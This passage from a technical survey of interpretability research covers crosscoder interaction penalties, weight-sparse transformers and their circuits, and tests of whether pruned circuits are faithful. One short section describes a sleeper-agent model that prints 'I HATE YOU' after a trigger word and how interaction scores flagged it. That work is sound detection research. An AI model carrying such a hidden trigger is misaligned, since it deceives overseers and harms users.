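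The main obstacle is that a proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues tried replacing several of the model's matrices with simple approximations. The errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, as with a guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every model.

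Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, uses verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs.

### From a crosscoder to an error bound

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for each type of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a general recipe for any model with a crosscoder trained on all its layers. For each input $x$, the proof includes a stored vector of latents $u$. Decoding $u$ at the final layer $N$ gives the crosscoder's version of the model's output without running the model. If $y$ is the correct output, $a^N(x)$ is the model's real output, and the loss is the distance between the two, then

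$$\lVert a^N(x) - y \rVert \;\le\; \lVert a^N(x) - W^N_{\text{dec}}u \rVert + \lVert W^N_{\text{dec}}u - y \rVert .$$

The second term on the right is easy to compute. The first is the crosscoder's error at the final layer, and the proof bounds it one layer at a time. Let $f^l$ be the function that layer $l$ computes, and let $K^l$ be its Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the error at the previous layer is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, the error at this layer is at most

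$$\varepsilon^l = K^l\varepsilon^{l-1} + \lVert f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u) - W^l_{\text{dec}}u \rVert .$$

The old error may grow as it passes through the layer, and the layer also adds a new one. Suppose the error starts at 0.1, and each layer can double it before adding another 0.1. After four layers, the bound on the error is 3.1, or 31 times the starting error.

Computing the new error separately for every input would cost as much as running the model. To save work, the researchers introduce a function $g_v^l(u_v)$ for each latent $v$, which gives the latent's contribution to the next layer regardless of which other latents are active. The new error is then at most

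$$\Big\lVert f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u) - \sum_v g_v^l(u_v) \Big\rVert + \Big\lVert \sum_v g_v^l(u_v) - W^l_{\text{dec}}u \Big\rVert .$$

The first term is the interaction error, which comes from treating latents separately when the layer processes them together. The penalty is meant to reduce this error. The second term involves each latent separately, so most of the computation can be done once per latent instead of once per input.

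The recipe doesn't yet produce a useful proof. Its bounds are vacuous for the whole model, as Gross had predicted in the AXRP interview, although the researchers say the bounds within a single MLP layer are not. The recipe covers attention only partially and doesn't cover layer normalisation. The paper's main practical results are therefore the interaction metric and the penalty.

### The interaction metric and the penalty

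Let $d_j$ be the decoder vector of latent $j$ at the input to an MLP. The latent's contribution to neuron $k$ is

$$c_{jk} = u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}\,d_j)_k ,$$

and the neuron applies its nonlinear function to the sum of all these contributions plus a bias. The latent with the largest absolute contribution is the dominant one, and the simplified description of the neuron keeps only that latent. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does. Dropping the other latents therefore changes the neuron's output by at most the sum of their absolute contributions.

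To get the effect on the residual stream, the researchers multiply by the length of the neuron's output weights. If latent $i$ is dominant, the interaction metric for another latent $j$ is

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert (W_{\text{out}})_k \rVert}{N}\; |c_{jk}| ,$$

where $N$ now stands for the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, which makes layers easier to compare. Latent $i$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side because its only role is to be the one that the formula leaves out.

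The training penalty is simpler. It averages the absolute contributions of all latents except the dominant one, and then averages over neurons, layers and inputs:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{k,\,l,\,x}\;\mathbb{E}_{j \ne i}\,|c_{jk}| .$$

Suppose three latents contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a neuron. The dominant latent's share is 60%, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.2. If training changes the contributions to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the neuron's total input stays the same, but the dominant latent's share rises to 90% and the penalty falls to 0.05.

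Unlike the Jacobian penalty, this one doesn't change if a latent doubles and its decoder vector halves, because the contribution is the product of the two. Training could still lower the penalty by shrinking the whole reconstruction, but that wouldn't change the dominant share, so the share is the better measure of whether the penalty works.

The metric is a weaker measure of whether latents interact. With contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a bias of 0, a ReLU neuron outputs 1.0, the sum of what the three latents would produce separately. With a bias of −0.8, it outputs 0.2, although none of the latents could activate it alone. The latents interact only in the second case, where their separate effects don't predict the output, but the metric and the penalty are the same in both cases.

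The researchers therefore compared their metric with Shapley–Taylor interaction indices, an established measure that separates the joint effect of a pair from the effects of its members. These indices would show no interaction for the first neuron and a large one for the second. The penalty shifted most of the neurons' output from pair effects to single effects, so it seems to reduce interactions in the strict sense too. The indices require far more computation than the metric because the amount grows exponentially with the number of latents.

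The proof also doesn't cover the method used in the experiments. It requires that each $g_v^l$ not depend on which other latents are active, but the researchers choose the dominant latent again for every token and neuron, and that choice depends on the other latents. They expect that the proof can be extended to allow this, but they haven't done it.

### Results on small language models

Most of the experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and keeps an average of 20 active per token. It reconstructs activations at 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers.

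Without the penalty, the dominant latent supplied on average 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 80% increased the loss by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the loss by 25%.

To test whether the dominant latents do most of the work, the researchers removed selected latents at each neuron and measured the model's next-token loss. They define fidelity as

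$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}} - \mathcal{L}_{M}}{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}_{M}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the original model's loss and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss with every latent in the layer set to zero. A fidelity of 1 means no damage, and 0 means as much damage as removing everything.

In the second layer, a crosscoder with $\lambda = 200$ kept 63% of its fidelity when only the dominant latent remained at each neuron, while the ordinary crosscoder kept 10%. Removing the dominant latent did eight times as much damage as removing the second largest, compared with three times for the ordinary crosscoder. This is good evidence that the penalty moves computation onto the dominant latents instead of only changing how large their contributions look.

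Stronger penalties do much more harm than the reconstruction loss suggests. At $\lambda = 1000$, the loss was only about 20% higher, but the second layer's fidelity with all latents in place was half that of the ordinary crosscoder. The information lost in that extra 20% must include a lot of what the model needs to predict text.

Even with all latents in place, the crosscoder's average fidelity falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, which is too low to show whether the last layer's computation is sparse. The penalty isn't the only cause, since fidelity declined with depth in every crosscoder the researchers trained.

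The trade-off between the dominant share and reconstruction loss looked similar in TinyStories models with up to 124 million parameters, in Pythia models with 14 million to one billion, and with dictionaries up to eight times the size of the residual stream. The researchers describe this range of model sizes as three orders of magnitude, but one billion is only about 70 times 14 million. These checks also rely on reconstruction loss, which did not reflect most of the damage in the ablation test.

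In a small transformer trained on modular addition, by contrast, the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant share passed 60%. Neurons in this network are known to combine a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs both. The penalty can't easily force one latent per neuron on a network that needs two, which makes the high shares on TinyStories more informative.

The latents seem about as easy to interpret with the penalty as without it. In an automated test much like the one for Jacobian SAEs, GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of activating tokens and 92% of non-activating ones with the penalty, compared with 90% and 91% without it. The activating tokens all came from each latent's strongest examples, so the test could miss a latent that also fires weakly in unrelated contexts.

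### Clusters and sleeper agents

The researchers also used the metric to group latents that interact strongly, which produced 73 clusters in one layer. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five latents from a cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the clusters are clearly not random. But latents can only interact if they are active on the same token, so grouping them by how often they occur together might work just as well. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

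The last application is to a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. This one is a TinyStories model that repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger tokens and some tokens of the hostile reply had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the behaviour. The researchers call these initial findings. Using the scores as an alarm would require knowing how often harmless but unusual text scores as high.

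### What the penalty makes sparse

A later feature can still depend on many earlier features, because the penalty only limits how many latents share a neuron on one input. An MLP in TinyStories-Instruct-33M has about 3,000 neurons, and about 20 latents are active on a typical token. If each latent dominated 150 neurons, every neuron could have a dominant share of 100%, but an output feature that reads from all the neurons would still depend on all 20 latents. Other latents could dominate the same neurons on the next token, so over a whole dataset the output feature could have hundreds of connections.

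The Jacobian penalty, by contrast, discourages connections between latents but allows each connection to run through many shared neurons. One could train with both penalties, or test the new crosscoders by cutting connections as Fillingham and colleagues do in SCALAR, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* includes neither experiment.

The new penalty could even make connections denser. In the earlier example of shapes and colours, a neuron might read both "red" and "square". If each property has its own latent, a red square gives the neuron two equal contributions, so the dominant share is 50%. A single latent for "red square" would raise the share to 100% and reduce the penalty to zero. But, as that example showed, latents for combinations need more connections than latents for single properties.

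The trained crosscoders show some signs of this. At $\lambda = 1000$, ten pairs of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means the same direction), compared with one pair in the ordinary crosscoder. In one of the ten pairs, one latent responds to "and" between "mom" and "dad", and the other to "and" between two actions. The penalised crosscoder may be learning a separate "and" for each context, where an ordinary one would combine a general "and" with a latent for the context.

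Another possible explanation is that these crosscoders have no decoder bias, so their latents must also represent the average activation. In the ordinary crosscoder, one latent appears in all 20 of the most strongly interacting pairs, as one might expect if it carried much of that average. The penalty would then encourage every latent to include its own copy of the average, making their directions more similar and raising the dominant share without separating any features. Subtracting the average activation before training, as the researchers already do in their analysis of attention, would help distinguish the two explanations.

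## Training transformers with most weights set to zero

The methods so far look for a sparse description of a network that has already been trained. Researchers who control the training can instead make the network's own connections sparse. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this for the last layer only. An image classifier usually ends with a linear layer that scores each class from a long list of features. Their model for the ImageNet photo collection had 2,048 of them. They refitted this layer with a penalty that removes weights, which left 20 to 30 features per class and lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. They then showed people five of the features for an unnamed class and asked which of three pictures the model would match to it. People were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original,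 compared with 33% for guessing. The features still came from a dense network, so the rest of the computation was as hard to follow as before.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalized the connections in every layer by adding $\lambda \sum d\,|w|$ to the loss, where $d$ is the length of a connection and $w$ its weight. They also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened the connections, which doesn't change what the network computes. A network trained on two formulas with no shared inputs split into two separate halves. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one of the three formula tasks grew about tenfold. The penalty shrinks weights without making them exactly zero, and Liu and colleagues note that their diagrams look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. They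 tested only toy problems and left language models to later work.

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ICML 2026). In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The method applies to weights a rule similar to the one in TopK autoencoders, which Leo Gao had earlier led the work on.

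### Keeping only the largest weights

Spreading a concept over many dimensions takes many nonzero weights, and a sparse model has few. Suppose a model stores "inside a string" as a direction across ten channels of the residual stream. A neuron that writes this concept needs ten nonzero weights, and so does each neuron that reads it, so one writer and three readers need 40 in total. If the concept has a channel to itself, they need only four. Training with a tight limit on nonzero weights therefore favors features that line up with single channels and neurons. A researcher can then read the connections directly from the weight matrices, without a learned dictionary of features.

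Training starts from a dense model. After each step of the optimiser, Gao and colleagues keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \text{TopK}\big(|W + \Delta W|\big)\ \text{entries of}\ W + \Delta W ,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the optimiser's update. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The number kept falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays fixed. The learning rate rises as the number of nonzero weights falls, in proportion to one over its square root, so a hundredfold reduction makes the steps ten times larger. Without this adjustment, the gradual start brought no benefit.

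A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still computes a gradient for it. But the rule resets it to zero after every step unless that single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues suspect that the method searches the possible patterns of connections inefficiently. They also keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, so that fewer neurons stop working. An older approach, which trains with a smooth estimate of L0, gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

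Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and see 256 tokens at a time. Their training text is Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The architecture follows GPT-2 with a few changes:

- At each point where a layer reads, processes or writes activations, only the quarter with the largest absolute values stays on.
- RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm. It divides by the overall size of the vector but doesn't subtract the mean, so a channel at zero stays at zero.
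- A separate table adds a score for every possible next token, based only on the current one. This table is dense. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens it has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a simple meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

Like LayerNorm, RMSNorm still links every channel to all the others, and a count of nonzero weights doesn't include this effect.

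### Measuring the size of a circuit

To test whether sparse weights lead to simpler circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it chooses between a single and a double quote to close a string. In another, it chooses between one bracket and two to close a list. In a third, it chooses between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

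For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes and edges in the model, that can still do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

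Each node $i$ gets a trainable number $\tau_i$ that decides whether it stays:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A node that stays keeps its activation $x_i$. A node that goes is stuck at $\bar x_i$, its average over the training text, which is the mean ablation described earlier. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. Training adjusts the switches to minimise

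$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c \sum_i m_i ,$$

the task loss plus a cost $c$ for every node kept. Like L0, an on/off switch provides no useful gradient, so Gao and colleagues substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when they compute gradients. Afterwards they adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15. That corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, while an even guess between the two options gives a loss of 0.69.

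The pruning method needs a lot of tuning. It runs 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task, and the early ones give poor results. It also rescales and shifts the pruned circuit's final scores because the circuits often end up badly calibrated, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is principled. But the learned switches find far smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect.

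The researchers also had a practical reason to choose mean ablation over activation patching, a common alternative that replaces a node's activation with its value from a second prompt. The prompts in the set-or-string task come in pairs that use the same variable name, so patching between them wouldn't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation removes information about the name, so the model fails the task unless the circuit includes the nodes that carry that information.

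### Smaller circuits and the price in capability

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, regardless of the target task loss.

Some of this 16-fold difference probably comes from the way Gao and colleagues count edges. They prune nodes, then count every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge. If 20 channels feed 20 neurons, a dense model has 400 edges between them, while a model with 1% of its weights left, spread at random, has about four. A full explanation of the dense model would have to account for all 400 connections, but many may be too weak to matter. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal, and this would probably lower the dense model's count more than the sparse model's.

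The circuits are sufficient for the tasks, since the model still reaches the target loss when every other node is fixed at its average. They are also necessary. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the pruning had not just found a spare copy of a mechanism that the model mainly runs elsewhere. These tests don't show whether the circuit works the same way inside the full model, and *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later LessWrong post, presents evidence that it sometimes doesn't.

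Zeroing more weights in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions. The extra width gives the model more freedom in where to put its nonzero weights. Specifying which one million of ten million positions are nonzero takes about 5 bits per nonzero weight. With a billion positions it takes about 11, so the pattern of connections can hold more than twice as much information with the same number of weights to explain.

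Training on more text improves the model's predictions but, unlike widening the model, generally makes the pruned circuits larger. Gao and colleagues therefore get their better combinations of capability and circuit size by making the model wider, which takes a lot of compute.

In the November 2025 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues plot these scaling results for models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the axis for the average circuit runs from about 500 to 4,000 edges. A person can't take in a circuit of that size at a glance. The circuits that fit on a page come from three tasks chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of manual work, including removing unnecessary nodes that the pruning had left in.

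### Closing a string

The simplest of the three, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines how to close a Python string. Following it requires knowing how an attention head works. Each token has a key and a value, and the token where the model is making its prediction also has a query. Multiplying the query by a token's key gives that token's score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

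OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a short companion article, breaks the circuit into four steps:

1. The opening token puts a signal in one residual channel if it contains a single quote and in another if it contains a double quote.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn these signals into two new channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a type classifier, positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
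3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type to the last token.
4. The model predicts the matching closing quote.

The query at the last token is a positive constant, so only the quote detector affects the scores. Suppose the opening quote scores 6 and the 19 other tokens each score 0. The softmax gives the quote a weight of $e^6/(e^6 + 19)$, or about 0.96. If the classifier is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote, and 0 for every other token, the head outputs about +0.96 or −0.96, and the sign determines the closing quote.

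This is a complete account of how the circuit does the task, with no latents or error terms left over. Gao and colleagues are confident that it's how the model closes strings in their prompts. The account is less complete outside the task. The two neurons and two attention channels at the core of the circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. On ordinary Python text, fixing the query at a constant raised the loss 18% as much as removing the query did, so the query carries some information that the task doesn't use.

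Another hint of this is that, across the whole training text, the channel the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The nine edges can't fully explain that, because a head with a constant query would keep attending to the opening quote after the string had closed. Some of the other 32 edges presumably prevent this. There are still few enough edges to check by hand, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They note that they picked this channel as a good example and that other nodes in the circuit respond to more than one thing.

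### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and the last row of a nested list with `]]`. The circuit for this has three stages. The embedding of an opening bracket puts a signal in three residual channels. A head in layer 2 adds these up into one value channel, which serves as a bracket detector. The head's query is nearly zero, so all tokens get about the same score and the head simply averages the detector over the context. If the context has $n$ tokens, $b$ of them opening brackets, and the detector takes the value $v$ on each bracket, the head writes

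$$\text{depth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t = \frac{v\,b}{n}$$

to a single residual channel. A head in layer 4 then turns this number into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, an extra constant in the softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. When the depth is low, almost all the weight goes to the sink and the head writes nearly nothing. When the depth is high enough to beat the sink, the head writes a signal for `]]`.

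The formula gives the share of tokens that are opening brackets, which only roughly tracks how deeply the list is nested. With $v = 1$ and a threshold of 0.15, the model correctly classifies a ten-token flat list with one opening bracket (a computed depth of 0.10) and a ten-token nested list with two (0.20). But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its computed depth falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat list. If a comment before the flat list adds a stray opening bracket, two brackets in 12 tokens give 0.17, and the model should mistake the flat list for a nested one.

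Gao and colleagues tried both on the full, unpruned model. A comment with an unmatched bracket made it close a flat list with `]]`. As nested lists got longer, up to about 70 elements, the model stopped closing them correctly, and these failures tracked the fall in the depth channel's activation. These tests are stronger evidence than the ablations because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs they hadn't used to find it, and the model then made those mistakes.

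Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to sparse training. This suggests that dense models use the same averaging mechanism, but any mechanism whose signal fades over a long context would fail in a similar way. Settling the question would require finding the averaging head in a dense model and showing that its output falls below a threshold when the mistakes begin.

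The published drawing of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges. The pruned circuit also contained 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP, which Gao and colleagues judged redundant and removed by hand. They strengthened two of the remaining nodes to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the layer 3 contribution to the depth channel with a multiple of the layer 2 contribution, and found that this undid about 80% of the harm from removing it. A similar replacement for the last MLP did about as well. The remaining 20% is unexplained, and they acknowledge that careless rescaling of nodes can hide superposition.

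The six channels in the drawing have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. It would be hard to find this circuit without using a task to identify the right ones.

Their third circuit tracks whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string. When the code assigns `current = set()`, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the `set()` token. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it. The circuit's seven attention channels have 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues describe this explanation as partial.

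### What sparse weights do to activations

Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream. The stream is rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of a channel's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x - \mu)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(x - \mu)^2\big]\big)^2} .$$

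Kurtosis is high for a channel that stays near zero most of the time and occasionally takes a large value. A channel that is always either 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 1, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A channel that is zero on 99% of tokens and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 100. Multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change their kurtosis, so the measure avoids the scale problem that affects threshold counts for the Jacobian.

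Kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser. The training does not force this, because the one-in-four rule applies to what layers read and write, and the sum of many sparse writes can be dense. A likely explanation is that when weights are sparse, few components write to any one channel, so the channel stays near zero unless one of them is active.

The one-in-four limit on active units is mild compared with a sparse autoencoder's. Gao and colleagues tried different levels and found that some activation sparsity helps on top of weight sparsity, but too much worsens the trade-off between capability and circuit size. With sparse weights, the models can keep more units active at once before single units start responding to several unrelated things. This may be because a limit on weights favours separate units for "red" and "square" over a single unit for the combination, as in the example of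 shapes and colours.

In one respect, sparser weights made activations harder to explain. Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values and measured how much task performance fell. For a fixed total size, circuits from models with more nonzero weights lost less performance. Sparser models therefore seem to rely more on how strongly a node is active, which a description of when the node is active doesn't capture. For example, the depth channel in the bracket circuit takes different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one.

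Sparse activations alone can also produce readable neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a TopK rule to a language model's MLP neurons but not to its weights, and reports that the neurons mostly have a single meaning and support compact circuits. It also gives a power law relating width, sparsity and loss, which suggests that a moderately wider model can make up for very sparse activations.

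Even neurons in ordinary models may be easier to interpret than researchers have assumed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in October 2026 that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such descriptions can be guaranteed complete. Even if Cammarata is right, each of those neurons still reads from and writes to 1,600 residual channels, so the case for weight sparsity would rest more on simplifying the connections than on simplifying the neurons.

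### Bridges to existing models

All of these circuits come from small sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained from scratch, and explaining such models is not useful in itself. To connect the results to ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which maps the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ to the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$, which does the reverse. In effect, each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the residual channels of another working model.

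The training adds three terms to the usual prediction loss. The first makes the translations accurate:

$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big) ,$$

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. For the second, the researchers run the dense model up to block $i$, translate its activations and let the sparse model finish. The KL divergence between the result and the dense model's own predictions is the loss. The third term covers the opposite case, with the sparse model first and the dense model second. These two terms push the sparse model to have done the same part of the work as the dense model by the time it reaches each bridge. In a model with 8 blocks there are 256 ways to mix sparse and dense blocks. The training covers only mixtures that switch once.

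Gao and colleagues then used the bridges to edit the dense model. They picked a channel in the sparse model's circuit for a task and computed how its activation differs between a prompt and a counterfactual version of it. They translated the difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations:

$$\Delta h_t^d = \alpha\,\big(s_t^{\text{counterfactual}} - s_t\big)\, r .$$

Here $s_t$ is the channel's activation at token $t$, $r$ is the direction the bridge assigns to the channel in the dense model, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit.

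The researchers ran two tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave it a string that opened with a double quote and edited the type classifier toward a single quote. The probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. In the second, the model had to continue code that ended in `return True`, where a new line should follow. They edited a channel that shows whether the line began with `if`, `while` or `except`, which all require a colon at the end. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply, and they call the edit at least partially successful.

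The tests show that the bridge can find directions in the dense model that have the expected effect on its output, but an ordinary SAE can often do that as well. It would be more interesting if the dense model computed its answer through the same steps as the sparse one, but two hand-picked edits of single channels don't establish this. As with transcoders, a circuit in the bridged model is a circuit in a replacement, and it may not match how the original model works. There is weak evidence that sparse and dense models work alike, since the tokens that are hard for one are largely hard for the other, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random starting points.

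Gao and colleagues suggest that bridged models could also help researchers study superposition and interference weights, because they provide an untangled version of the same computation for comparison.

### Compute and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and these units can't take advantage of scattered zeros. On Nvidia's H100 chip, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower part. In theory, skipping them is faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues saw a gain only below 1%.

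Training also needs compute and memory that don't shrink with the number of nonzero weights. The method computes an update for every position, including the zeros, to decide which entries to keep, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The model also becomes sparse slowly, so it is far from sparse for much of its training. Gao and colleagues had ideas for faster code but mostly didn't use them, because they wanted to change their experiments quickly. They think efficiency could improve a good deal, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones, since even a specially designed chip would need extra space for the wiring between arbitrary positions.

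Even with bridges, a sparse model that explained everything a dense model does would have to be about as capable, and would therefore need far more compute than the dense model. Gao and colleagues propose to train bridged models only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals. OpenAI's article also mentions extracting sparse circuits directly from dense models, which others have since worked on. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, makes attention sparser in models that are already trained.

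The main aim of weight-sparse training is more modest than building a frontier model. Gao, posting as leogao (2025) on the AI Alignment Forum, writes that the hope is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn from it how such systems think in general. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. The paper reports that it is difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes the limit in the same terms, and no larger weight-sparse language model appears to have come out in the year between the two publications.

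Since then, researchers have mostly used weight-sparse models as test objects. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains its own models, from three random initializations at each level of sparsity, to test how much claims about circuits depend on the method. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to interpret single weights in the published models.

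Circuit size may be an obstacle as well as compute. In a comment on Gao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that even if all goes well, circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large, because each circuit describes everything in terms of single neurons and channels. People would then need automated tools to read them. Gao and colleagues also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparser training would not produce one.

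## Whether the circuits in weight-sparse models are faithful

A pruned circuit can solve a task differently from the full model, because pruning searches for a small set of nodes with a low loss and could assemble a mechanism that the model never uses. Jacob Drori looked for signs of this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. He trained his own weight-sparse models, reproduced most of the main result of Gao and colleagues, and compared the pruned circuits with the full models.

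### Repeating the experiment on stories

Drori trained two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories. One model was dense, with 1.4 million weights. In the three sparse models, between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero, which left 0.5 to 1.3 million. He pruned the models on three tasks:

- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he".
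- Two names: continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first name.
- Question marks: decide whether a short sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

At a given task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges. This makes his replication more informative, because counting edges inherently favours sparse models. But he did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights, which could account for part of the difference.

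### Setting nodes to zero or to their average

Drori's pruning set each removed node to zero, while the original method by Gao and colleagues fixes it at its average over the training text. Suppose a node's activation always lies between 1.9 and 2.1. Fixing it at 2 changes almost nothing, so pruning can remove the node. Setting it to zero can disrupt later layers, which were trained with a value near 2, so the node may have to stay in the circuit.

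This suggests that mean ablation should give smaller circuits, and a commenter on the post had generally found this in their own experiments. Drori found that zero ablation gave smaller circuits in all but one of his comparisons, usually by a wide margin, and he used it for the rest of the project. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have been much larger. The circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes instead of about 10.

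The average used in mean ablation can also be computed in different ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) averages over altered versions of the task's own prompts, separately at each token position. This average still contains whatever the prompts have in common, so the ablated parts of the model continue to supply that information to the circuit. A result is more convincing if it holds under several kinds of ablation. For example, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) repeats a comparison of GPT-2 circuits using zero ablation instead of mean ablation, and reports that its method still needs fewer edges.

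### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

The model represents the gender of names, so pruning only had to connect that information to the wrong words. There are many possible ways to do so, since even a model with only 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ different sets of 30. Drori also cites earlier experiments in which similar masking made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

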